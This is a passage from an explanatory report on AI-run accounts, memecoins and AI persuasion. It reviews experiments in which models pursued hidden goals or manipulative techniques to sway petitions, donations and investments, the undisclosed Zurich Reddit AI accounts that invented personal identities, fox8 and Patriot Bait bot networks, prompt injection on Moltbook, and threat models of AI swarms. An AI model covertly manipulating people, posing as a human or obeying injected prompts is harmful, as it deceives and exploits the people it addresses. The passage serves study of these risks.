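It is unclear what the foundation holds in late 2026. After the January 2025 sale it kept about 5.1 million Fartcoin, then worth $7.41 million. Rabbit (2026), in *What Is Fartcoin?*, puts the coin 92% below its record price of $2.48, which would make the same holding worth about $1 million. MDZ, in an undated column, claims that the bot earned $66 million and cannot spend any of it. The claim about spending is wrong, given the GOAT purchases. The $66 million looks more like a paper valuation near the peak than income, since all of the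 wallet's Fartcoin would have been worth about $50 million at the record price. There is also no sign that the bot has become the autonomous entity that Ayrey had in mind, and MDZ describes its legal position as a vacuum.

### Where the money came from

People may have bought GOAT because of what the bot wrote, because Andreessen and the press had made it famous, or because they expected other traders to buy.

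If the bot's words led people to buy, coins should rise just after it mentions them, including coins that nobody else is discussing. Some did. GOAT went from $4,000 to $19 million around the time of the endorsement, and on October 21 a coin called Russell rose 30% within hours of a brief endorsement, according to the *Truth Terminal* reconstruction. But by then a mention reached a large audience that included many traders, so the rise may reflect the account's reach more than what it said. SCOOP is harder to attribute to the bot's words, because the idea came from an old conversation between the two Claude models, not from Truth Terminal's posts.

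If similar bots without a famous patron did worse, that would suggest Andreessen's endorsement and the press coverage mattered most. Lazar mentions another AI account, Fi, which had a coin launched in its honour shortly before GOAT. That coin failed, but one failure proves little, especially since most memecoins fail. Andreessen's gift also came three months before GOAT, so it could not have started the October rise alone, though it had given the bot a reputation and a story that was easy to retell. The viral AISafetyMemes post already gave the coin's value as $150 million, so the post could have contributed only to the later part of the rise.

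Traders betting on each other's attention would respond to anything, however trivial, that changed their guess about what others would buy. GOAT once plummeted because someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human wrote the posts, though language models also misspell words and nothing about the coin had changed. Even buyers who didn't care who wrote the posts had reason to sell if they expected others to care. Promoters who sent their coins to the bot's wallet were also betting on other people's attention. In January 2025, CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* reported a jump after a disclosure from Ayrey, with no new endorsement from the bot. The purchases he disclosed would have pushed the price up in any case.

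Memecoins also give their holders a reason to recruit. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* quotes Ayrey as saying that the coin "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide". Everyone who bought GOAT stood to gain if the joke reached more people, and swarms of automated accounts on X were already promoting coins tied to popular memes, so the bot gained promoters without having to pay or persuade them.

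Most likely, the bot's posts and Andreessen's gift made this coin stand out from the thousands of others, and traders betting that others would buy it made it so large. How much each contributed is unknown, because the endorsement was itself news and everything happened within a few days. The blockchain preserves every trade, so a researcher could compare GOAT's price in the two hours before 1:28 am with its price in the two hours after, and do the same for the hundreds of other tokens in the wallet, some of which the bot mentioned and most of which it presumably did not. That would measure how much a mention moved the price but not why people responded, because someone who was charmed by the joke and someone who expected others to be charmed would have made the same purchase.

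## Experiments on whether AI can get people to act and give money

GOAT's rise had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have bought the coin without Truth Terminal's posts. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants talk to a persuasive AI, then compare them with the rest. Most such experiments have measured opinions, which people can report without acting or spending money. Testing whether AI-written text can get people to act and pay requires measuring behaviour, as several experiments from 2025 and 2026 did. Their participants signed petitions, gave away part of a bonus, or staked it on an investment.

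### Petitions and small donations

The largest of these experiments tested whether a conversation with AI could get people to sign a real petition. Hackenburg and colleagues, a team that included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran it in two rounds, in September 2025 and March 2026, with a total of 14,779 UK adults. They randomly assigned each participant a petition on a cause such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. Each participant then chatted by text for about seven minutes with a commercial language model. The researchers instructed the model to get the person to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling, and had the same chance to sign afterwards. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the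 organisation behind the petition, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first round and by 19.7 points in the second, which used some newer models and different instructions. Earlier randomised studies of petitions, including some that used face-to-face canvassing, mostly found similar or smaller effects, though their methods varied a good deal.

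Donations rose much less. In the first round, participants had a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the petition's organisation. The persuasive conversation raised the average gift by 8p, or by 12p among people with the £2 and £4 bonuses. Participants could also raise money by clicking a button up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked with the persuasive model made 2.3 more clicks on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

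The conversation had a clearer effect on which charity received the money. When participants could move their donation to an independent charity evaluator, those in the persuasive group were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was. In the second round, participants chose where to send 25p that they could not keep, and the conversation made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the petition's organisation. These results suggest that it is easier for AI to influence where people send money they have already decided to give than to get them to give more.

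### Why opinions and actions came apart

The instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions tested in the first round, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Across the eight strategies compared in the second round, it was 0.18.

These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With only eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, so there was little variation for opinion change to predict.

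The results for individual strategies are more informative. Different sets of instructions had the model give facts about the issue, give evidence of what one person's action achieves, arouse empathy and outrage, help the person plan when and how to sign, describe the person as someone who acts on their values, lead them through a series of growing commitments, or get them to imagine regretting doing nothing. The last set let the model combine all of these strategies as it went along.

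All eight strategies increased signing. The combined approach increased it the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and growing commitments at 20.6. Presenting facts about the issue increased signing the least, by 16.2 points, even though it changed opinions more than any other strategy. In both rounds, opinions changed more in conditions where participants reported learning more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but reported learning had no such relationship with signing.

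The likely explanation is that, as mentioned earlier, the conversations mainly changed sceptics' opinions and supporters' behaviour. Suppose one participant starts at 2 on a seven-point scale of support and another at 6. New facts might move the sceptic all the way to 4, but someone with a neutral view still has little reason to sign. The supporter might stay at 6 and sign anyway, because the conversation prompted them to act on a view they already held. A strategy that works especially well on sceptics will therefore change opinions substantially but add few signatures. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions barely moved only because they were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern.

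For an agent with a token, existing followers are the closest equivalent to prior supporters. Which strategy the agent uses may matter less than whether it gets those followers into a conversation, since the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart. An agent that used only facts about the issue, with no emotional pressure, would have achieved about two-thirds of the best strategy's effect.

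### AI against debaters and canvassers

The petition study compared AI with no persuasion at all, so it can't show whether a skilled person would have done as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

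All the human persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. One group was the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies that everyone would argue about and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The team also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

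| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The table shows each shift relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. AI was more persuasive than every human group. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each individual was, and none of the debaters, tournament performers or online workers exceeded the AI average. The best, a coached debater, was 4 points below it.

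The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters in a condition where the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. Normally the AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is the number of factual claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. But this is a correlation, and the restriction reduced length, speed and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

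The debaters' figures suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. They still tied with a restricted AI that made about 12. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they persuaded people in some way other than making claims.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Someone promoting a token might therefore persuade people about as well with invented facts as with real ones, at least until somebody checked.

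### Raising money for Save the Children

Facts had been the weakest way to get petitions signed, so AI's lead in arguments about policy might not have carried over to donations. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants texted with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6 for about ten minutes, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed the AI to offer concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

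Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised giving by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21p per person), and canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (about 7p). The share of people who gave something was 6 points higher with AI than with canvassers. AI had a larger effect on the size of gifts, and people who gave after talking with it gave an average of 12.9 points more of their bonus than those who gave after talking with canvassers.

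The canvassers were at a disadvantage because the test took place entirely in text. They could not use their voices or physical presence, and they could not paste in prepared answers. The result therefore shows that AI is the better fundraiser in text chat, which is also where an AI agent would operate.

The effect is also much larger than in the petition study, where conversations raised the share of the bonus people gave by 4.9 percentage points. One likely reason is that this AI asked for a donation, while most models in the petition study mainly asked for a signature. Save the Children is also better known than some of the organisations behind the petitions.

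### What remained months later

In September 2026 the team contacted everyone again. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the policy experiments replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had registered plans in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

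How much this fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A political campaign needs people to stay persuaded until they vote. An agent that wants a payment can ask for it during the conversation, and the donor can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment if their enthusiasm fades. But an agent that wants a second payment may have to persuade the donor again. Fading is also a problem for an agent that wants people to keep holding its token, since they can sell whenever they lose interest.

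### Staking a bonus on an investment

People who buy a token usually hope to make money, unlike people who give to charity, so the finance arm of the Google DeepMind study is a closer comparison. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Of these, 3,309 were in the finance arm, and the rest took part in similar tests on public policy and health.

Participants believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between two funds the researchers had invented, one steady and one risky. Some then discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to promote one fund without saying so. Others turned over cards with arguments for one fund. Everyone then made a final division.

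Each participant then received a small extra bonus, £1 in the UK, and could keep it or stake it on the plan they had just made. The researchers said they would test the plan against past market data. A gain of more than 5% would double the stake, a similar loss would halve it, and anything in between would leave it unchanged. Participants believed the money was at risk when they decided, and learned only at the end that there was no test.

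The researchers gave the AI two sets of instructions. In one, they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to fear. In the other, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The percentages below come from the study's participant counts.

| Outcome in the finance arm | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a hidden goal | Cards |
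|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Moved much further towards a fund they already preferred | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Staked some or all of the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Asked to consult a financial adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |

AI had a large effect on how people divided the imaginary money and a smaller one on what they did with the bonus. The cards were also one-sided, so these figures measure how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading biased material. Such cards are harder to outperform than a neutral chat.

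The bonus result is weak evidence that participants obeyed the AI, because they staked money on their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured. Someone who rejected the AI's advice and staked money on their own choice counts the same as someone who followed it. Staking was also an attractive bet, since a £1 stake would return about £1.17 on average if a gain, a loss and a flat result were equally likely. The measure therefore shows that talking with the AI made people more confident in their plans, but not that the AI persuaded them to make a bad investment.

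Telling the AI to manipulate people, rather than only giving it a hidden goal, made little difference to what they did. The differences in staking (about two points) and in switching funds could easily be due to chance. The instruction had a reliable effect only on people who already leaned towards the promoted fund. It did change what the AI wrote, at least in the public-policy arm, where the researchers counted manipulative cues. These appeared in 30.3% of responses when the AI was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. An operator might therefore get most of the benefit just by giving an agent something to sell, and a check that looks only for instructions to manipulate would miss such an agent.

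In the finance arm, the share of people who staked their bonus differed significantly between all three countries, and India differed more from the UK and the US than they did from each other. These comparisons combine people who talked with the AI and people who saw only the cards, so they are not evidence that AI persuades people better in one country than in another. The differences could reflect local attitudes to risk or to bonuses.

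The AI had less effect on whether people gave up money in the other arms. In the public-policy arm, about 15% of people who talked with the AI offered part of their bonus to a civic organisation, compared with 12% of those who saw the cards. In the health arm, 10% to 11% gave up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, compared with 10%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

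### When people liked the AI but paid no more

People can trust an AI's advice without changing what they do with their money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by entering participants in a lottery for £97 and asking how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But those who talked with ChatGPT pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

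Unlike the AI that raised money for Save the Children, this one had no instructions to increase giving. It tended to go along with whatever the person already planned, endorsing their intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It did not pressure people to give, even though the same model gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked it directly how to divide the prize. The lack of instructions may explain the null result, but the larger sum may also have made participants harder to influence.

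An AI that promotes products can strongly affect which ones people choose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a free book from a real catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot that actively promoted them. A chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally had little effect, so the difference came from what the chatbot wrote.

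The researchers then offered everyone a dollar for their book. Most people took it, and there was no reliable difference between the groups. The chatbot had changed which book people chose without making them value it more. This fits the petition study, where AI was better at redirecting donations than at increasing them. An agent may likewise be better at steering someone who is already shopping for a memecoin towards its own token than at persuading someone with no interest in crypto to buy.

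### From paid conversations to public posts

Most people who come across an AI agent see a short post, which leaves much less room for persuasion than a ten-minute conversation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments on such posts, each with about 650 Americans. Participants saw six donation appeals that looked like posts on X, each from a different cancer charity and no longer than 280 characters. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the rest. Participants then divided ten cents between the charities and themselves.

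The AI's posts did slightly better. In the first experiment, where the human writers had academic training in behavioural science, AI posts received an average of 14.2% of the ten cents and human posts 12.7%. In the second, where the writers were members of the public competing for a $10 prize, AI posts received 13.3% and human posts 10.5%. In both experiments, the difference was less than a third of a cent per post. All six posts competed for the same ten cents, so a better post could take money from the other charities without raising the total.

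The researchers also tailored some posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion. Tailoring made no difference to donations in the first experiment, but in the second it raised a post's share from 11.1% to 13.7%. Posts tailored to the wrong kind of reader did no better than generic ones, and in some comparisons did worse. This mismatch limits what an agent can gain by tailoring a public post, because everyone sees the same text.

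These small differences fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the AI lost its lead over experts when it was slowed down. Their restricted AI wrote about 55 words per message, and the AI-written donation posts averaged about 36. Messages that short cannot hold many facts. But the restricted AI still moved opinions about as much as a coached champion debater, and few operators could afford to have a champion debater answering followers all day.

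Short posts can also affect investment decisions. The Ontario Securities Commission's *OSC research uncovers concerns about finfluencers’ power of persuasion* describes a trading simulation with 1,465 Canadian social media users. Some saw posts promoting an asset in the style of "finfluencers", people who give investment tips online. Nearly 40% of those who saw the posts bought the asset, compared with about 10% of those who did not, according to Dentons' *The Ontario Securities Commission Releases Research Report on Finfluencers' Power of Persuasion*. People with no investing experience were the most easily influenced. The trading was simulated, and the experiment did not compare AI with human writers.

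A bigger obstacle to applying these results is that the researchers paid participants to stay in the conversation, while an agent's followers can scroll past. Suppose a million people see an agent's posts, one in a thousand starts a ten-minute conversation with it, and each of those people gives 21p more as a result, as in the Save the Children experiment. The agent would raise about £210. If one in ten started a conversation, it would raise about £21,000. As both Hackenburg teams point out, a change in how many people engage can matter far more than any difference between persuasive techniques.

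The sums were also small, and most of the money came from the researchers. Apart from the lottery prize, nobody could give away or stake more than a few pounds, and people may part with a bonus they received minutes ago more readily than with their savings. None of these experiments tested whether AI can get someone to spend hundreds of pounds of their own money.

In other ways, the experiments may understate what an agent can do. The participants had not dealt with the AI before, but an agent's followers have chosen to follow it and some already hold its token, which should make them easier to mobilise.

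An agent can also move a conversation to private messages, which can be much longer than a post. There the AI regains the length and speed that gave it an advantage over the debaters. It can tailor each message to one reader without putting off others. It can also talk with many people at once, though finding enough willing people would be the main difficulty. With about 70 conversations running at any time, a program could hold 10,000 ten-minute conversations in a day, about as many as the typical canvasser in the debating study had held in a whole career.

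*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, offers early evidence on private conversations that continue for days. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. With so few participants, this result is only suggestive. The two partners also recommended different apps, no money was involved, and the volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day.

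## What automated accounts have done to opinion and markets

Outside such experiments, nobody has agreed to read an AI's posts, and most accounts have few followers. The risk argument's second premise is that automated accounts can still reach enough people to matter. To assess this premise, researchers can measure how much the accounts post, how many people see the posts, and whether anyone changes what they think or do. Posts are fairly easy to count if a platform shares its data. Counting readers is harder, and to show that readers changed, researchers have to follow the same people over time or compare them with people who saw nothing, so there is far more evidence about posting than about effects.

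### Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election that impersonated Americans, largely to help Donald Trump. It relied on human labour, so it was a forerunner of AI-run accounts. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans to surveys they answered in April 2016 and again just before the election. They counted someone as exposed if a post from the campaign appeared in their feed, whether or not they read it. On that basis, they estimated that the campaign could have reached 32 million US users in eight months.

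The most exposed 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to posts from the Russian accounts, and the most exposed 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from these accounts, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median respondent received none from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people who already supported Trump.

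Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. The best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. That range applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of US adults. A gain of 0.78 points among them would be about 0.16 points across the whole electorate.

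The researchers did not control who saw the posts, so other differences between respondents could have hidden an effect. They also studied only Twitter, not the agency's posts on Facebook or any effect of hacked documents. Still, the campaign is a reason not to judge influence by how many people a post could have reached.

### Bots in stock and crypto markets

Promoters of obscure stocks have used bots to mention them alongside famous companies, where more people will see them. Twitter users tag a stock by putting a dollar sign before its ticker, as in $AAPL for Apple, and others search for that tag. In *Cashtag piggybacking*, Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018) collected about 9 million tweets with such tags from May to September 2017. They found that bursts of tweets about large companies also named many small companies in unrelated industries, mostly ones whose shares trade outside the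 main exchanges. Someone searching for $AAPL would therefore also see stocks they had never heard of.

Cresci and colleagues examined 25,957 accounts behind the 100 largest bursts. They classed 71% as bots, using a program that looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar sequences of actions. Twitter suspended 37% within months. This is good evidence of large-scale automated posting, but the researchers left its effect on prices to later work. Most of the bursts consisted of retweets, and bots that retweet one another may have few human readers.

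*Social media bots and stock markets* (Fan, Talavera and Tran, 2019) compared bot activity with trading, using three years of tweets about 55 large British companies. An account counted as a bot if, on more than half of its active days, it posted more than ten times, posted at least five times between midnight and 6 am, or repeated the same text three times or more. The average company received 1,852 tweets a day, about 97 of them from bots. When bot tweets rose by 1%, trading volume was 0.03% to 0.04% higher. By that estimate, 300 extra bot tweets in a day about the average company would go with about 4% to 6% more trading.

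The link with prices is weaker. Positive bot tweets were associated with slightly higher returns that day, but in Fan, Talavera and Tran's 2018 version of the paper, which used fewer tweets, bots had no significant effect on daily returns. They did have a negative intraday effect, which disappeared within 30 minutes.

Bot activity may also correlate with trading without causing it, since a bot that reposts headlines will be busiest when there is news to trade on. Fan and colleagues tried to rule this out by counting only tweets from before the market opened. The link with trading volume remained, but overnight news could still have driven both. Paydarzarnaghi and Rakowski (2026), in *Strategic bot activity in financial social media*, found that bots posted more about US stocks that were already doing badly and that investors were selling heavily. They think the bots make the declines and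 selling worse, but bots that merely followed bad news would produce much the same pattern.

In a crypto pump-and-dump, organisers hype a coin they hold and sell once other people have bought it. Mirtaheri, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and Analyzing Cryptocurrency Manipulations in Social Media*, identified 62,850 attempts on the messaging service Telegram. On average, the price spiked within an hour of the Telegram message and then declined, which did not happen at randomly chosen times. But the price passed the organisers' advertised target within that hour in fewer than 5% of cases. Bots were common on Twitter around these attempts. Of the 179 accounts that joined in more than 10,000 times, roughly four in five were bots, if accounts suspended by Twitter are counted as bots. The price spikes don't show how many outsiders the bots drew in, because the organisers' own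 groups were buying at the same time.

The pattern is similar for people with large followings. In *The Crypto-influencers*, Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) studied about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent influencers on more than 1,600 crypto assets. Prices tended to rise after a tweet and then fall over a longer period, according to an account from the Kelley School of Business, where three of the researchers work. Influencers may pick coins that are already attracting attention, so the tweets may not have caused all of the early rise.

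Blockworks' *Crypto returns are worse if Twitter bots drive engagement* describes a Yale study of more than a million tweets about 48 cryptocurrencies, in which coins with more bot posts had lower long-term returns. Buyers may have overpaid for coins that only looked popular, or weak projects may be more likely to use bots.

### The fox8 network

Older bots repeated themselves because someone had to write their posts. ChatGPT made it easy to write different posts for every account, and within months of its release somebody was using it to promote crypto websites. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to do this, and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts used stolen selfies, followed one another, and posted a mix of original tweets, replies and retweets, mostly about cryptocurrency.

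The researchers found the network because its operator carelessly let some accounts post ChatGPT's refusals, which included the phrase "as an AI language model". They searched for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output, but some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites. The researchers then collected every account from their search that linked to any of those sites. Software for recognising AI-written text could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones, so an operator who had filtered out the refusals might have escaped notice.

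fox8 posted a great deal to very few people. Its accounts had 74 followers on average, of which about 14 were other members of the network. That leaves 60 outsiders per account, or about 69,000 for the whole network even if nobody followed two of its accounts. Some of those outsiders were probably bots too. The accounts could also reach people by replying to popular crypto accounts, which have larger audiences. Yang and Menczer measured the network's activity, and nobody knows how many people clicked its links or lost money.

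### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

An account without followers can find readers by replying to people who want replies. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has nearly four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich used several accounts to post AI-written replies there without telling anyone. They reviewed each comment before posting it, according to a statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

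The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, which the forum's users award to comments that change their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers tested three versions of the AI. One wrote generic replies, one had learned the forum's style, and one tailored its arguments to the poster's age, gender and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's Reddit history. The tailored version succeeded 18% of the time, only one percentage point more than the generic one, while human commenters succeeded about 3% of the time.

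These percentages are hard to reconcile with the raw totals, since 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is about 8%. The discrepancy is probably because the researchers left many discussions out of the analysis. Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (2025) reports that they replied in more than a thousand but analysed nearly 500. Even 8% would be well above the human figure, but the human commenters were not a randomly chosen comparison group. They included people who wrote only one hurried line, and they may have picked different discussions.

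A delta also tends to overstate persuasion. Users give up nothing by awarding one, those who did had asked to hear the other side, and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later. A more serious problem is that the accounts lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another argued against a ban on paid surrogacy while claiming to have been a surrogate mother. A reader who changes their mind after hearing from a surrogate mother is responding partly to her experience, so the experiment can't separate the AI's skill at arguing from the effect of the experiences it invented.

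Critics objected mostly to the lies and the lack of consent. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers contacted the moderators only after they had finished collecting data. They also told the model, falsely, that participants had consented. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members believing they are talking to people. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it, and that asking permission would have made the study impossible.

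The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It judged the risks minimal and declined to stop publication, but the researchers decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* also reports that the faculty planned stricter reviews and that the draft did not name its authors. No journal has reviewed the draft, which describes the only field test of its kind. Its main finding is plausible, given how well AI did in controlled experiments, but its exact figures deserve little weight.

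### A patriot persona and fake war news

In 2026 the security company Trend Micro came across the working files of a Russian-speaking fraudster who ran a Telegram channel for American conservatives. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* calls the campaign "Patriot Bait". The man had started the channel in February 2021, when followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory were moving to Telegram after Facebook and Twitter removed them. By the time of the investigation, the channel had about 17,000 subscribers. Trend Micro found no sign that he wanted to change his subscribers' politics, and he called them "mammoths", Russian slang for people who are easy to cheat.

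From September 2025, the man automated much of the work with AI. Scripts sent news stories to Google's Gemini model, which rewrote them in the voice of an American veteran. He could approve each post or switch to automatic publishing. The first time he left the program running while he slept, it posted every 20 minutes all night and included Russian slang in the English posts. He then had Gemini write a schedule that kept the account quiet in the small hours and busy at midday in the eastern US. Gemini also helped him run servers and guess passwords. All this cost him almost nothing because he used API keys that were probably stolen.

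Even so, he made little money. He announced a token called HYPE, but blockchain records show that the scheme broke down before it brought in any meaningful sum. A chatbot that rewarded subscribers for recruiting their friends was not working when Trend Micro examined it. The known damage is at least one emptied crypto wallet, one infiltrated company and 29 compromised website administrator accounts, mostly from hacking and malware rather than persuasive posts. Trend Micro concludes that AI makes such operations larger but does not guarantee that they succeed. The channel had also existed for more than four years before AI began writing for it, so its 17,000 subscribers are weak evidence that AI can build an audience.

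In another investigation that year, ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency thefts and scams, connected a network of accounts posting fake war news to token scams. War news suits such scams because people look for it urgently and share it before checking it. In both cases, the operators first attracted readers with a subject those readers already cared about, then tried to sell them something.

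### Moltbook, a network for agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents could post and people could only watch, opened on January 28, 2026, and had more than 2.6 million registered agents by February 12. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 106,136 English posts from roughly the first week. They used software to sort the posts into 150 clusters based on their titles, then grouped the clusters into six themes. Token and market activity was the third-largest theme, with 19,121 posts (18%), after consciousness and identity (31%) and code and infrastructure (22%).

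Li and colleagues describe these agents as driving an autonomous economy, but post titles show only what the agents wrote about. An agent that says it wants to pay its own server bills may have no wallet, and its owner may have told it to write the post. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, who study the site at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, found people steering the bots. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler points out that the most prolific troublemakers, with names such as "AdolfHitler", were following instructions. Nearly 20% of the posts the pair analysed concerned cryptocurrency or AI-run finance, close to Li and colleagues' figure. Some agents promoted coins in ways that resembled pump-and-dump schemes.

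Agents on Moltbook posted a lot but seldom replied to those who commented on their posts. Half the posts received two comments or fewer, while one received 20,209. Attention was therefore scarce, even though the site's users were programs that could read all day.

Moltbook is a weak guide to how agents would influence people, because the clearest manipulation there was prompt injection, which made up more than 2% of the content. An agent that obeys an injected prompt has mistaken an outsider's message for its operator's orders, which human readers don't do. It has not been swayed by an argument or by pressure to conform. Agents also lack most of what makes people hard to persuade, such as a reputation among friends or a memory of having lost money before. A message that works on a thousand agents may therefore fail on people, and the reverse is just as likely.

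Agents that persuade other agents can still affect people indirectly. If someone lets an agent manage their wallet, whoever manipulates the agent can take that person's money. People also watched Moltbook from outside. A coin that thousands of agents are discussing may look popular to a human trader who doesn't know that one operator controls many of them.

### The case for worrying about swarms

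In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the Russian operation failed to change opinions and that field experiments find modest shifts in attitude, if any. But they attribute past campaigns' weak results to costly human labour, blunt messages and slow improvement, all of which language models can overcome. They are concerned about swarms, groups of AI agents that keep separate identities and memories while working towards a shared goal.

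"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" lists five things a swarm of AI agents could do that older bots could not. It could coordinate thousands of personas without a central script, enter particular communities with tailored messages, vary its behaviour enough to pass as a crowd of people, test messages continuously and keep the best ones, and stay in a community for years. The main danger the paper describes is false consensus, in which one operator's view looks like many independent opinions, as in the earlier example of twenty recommendations from one source.

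By late 2026, investigators had seen parts of this in separate places:

| Capability | Closest observed case | How it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | fox8 accounts followed and replied to one another | Their uniform behaviour suggested a fixed program, not joint planning |
| Entering communities | The Zurich accounts and the Patriot Bait persona | People chose the communities and could review the posts |
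| Passing as human | Reddit users apparently did not notice the Zurich accounts | Researchers removed harmful comments before posting |
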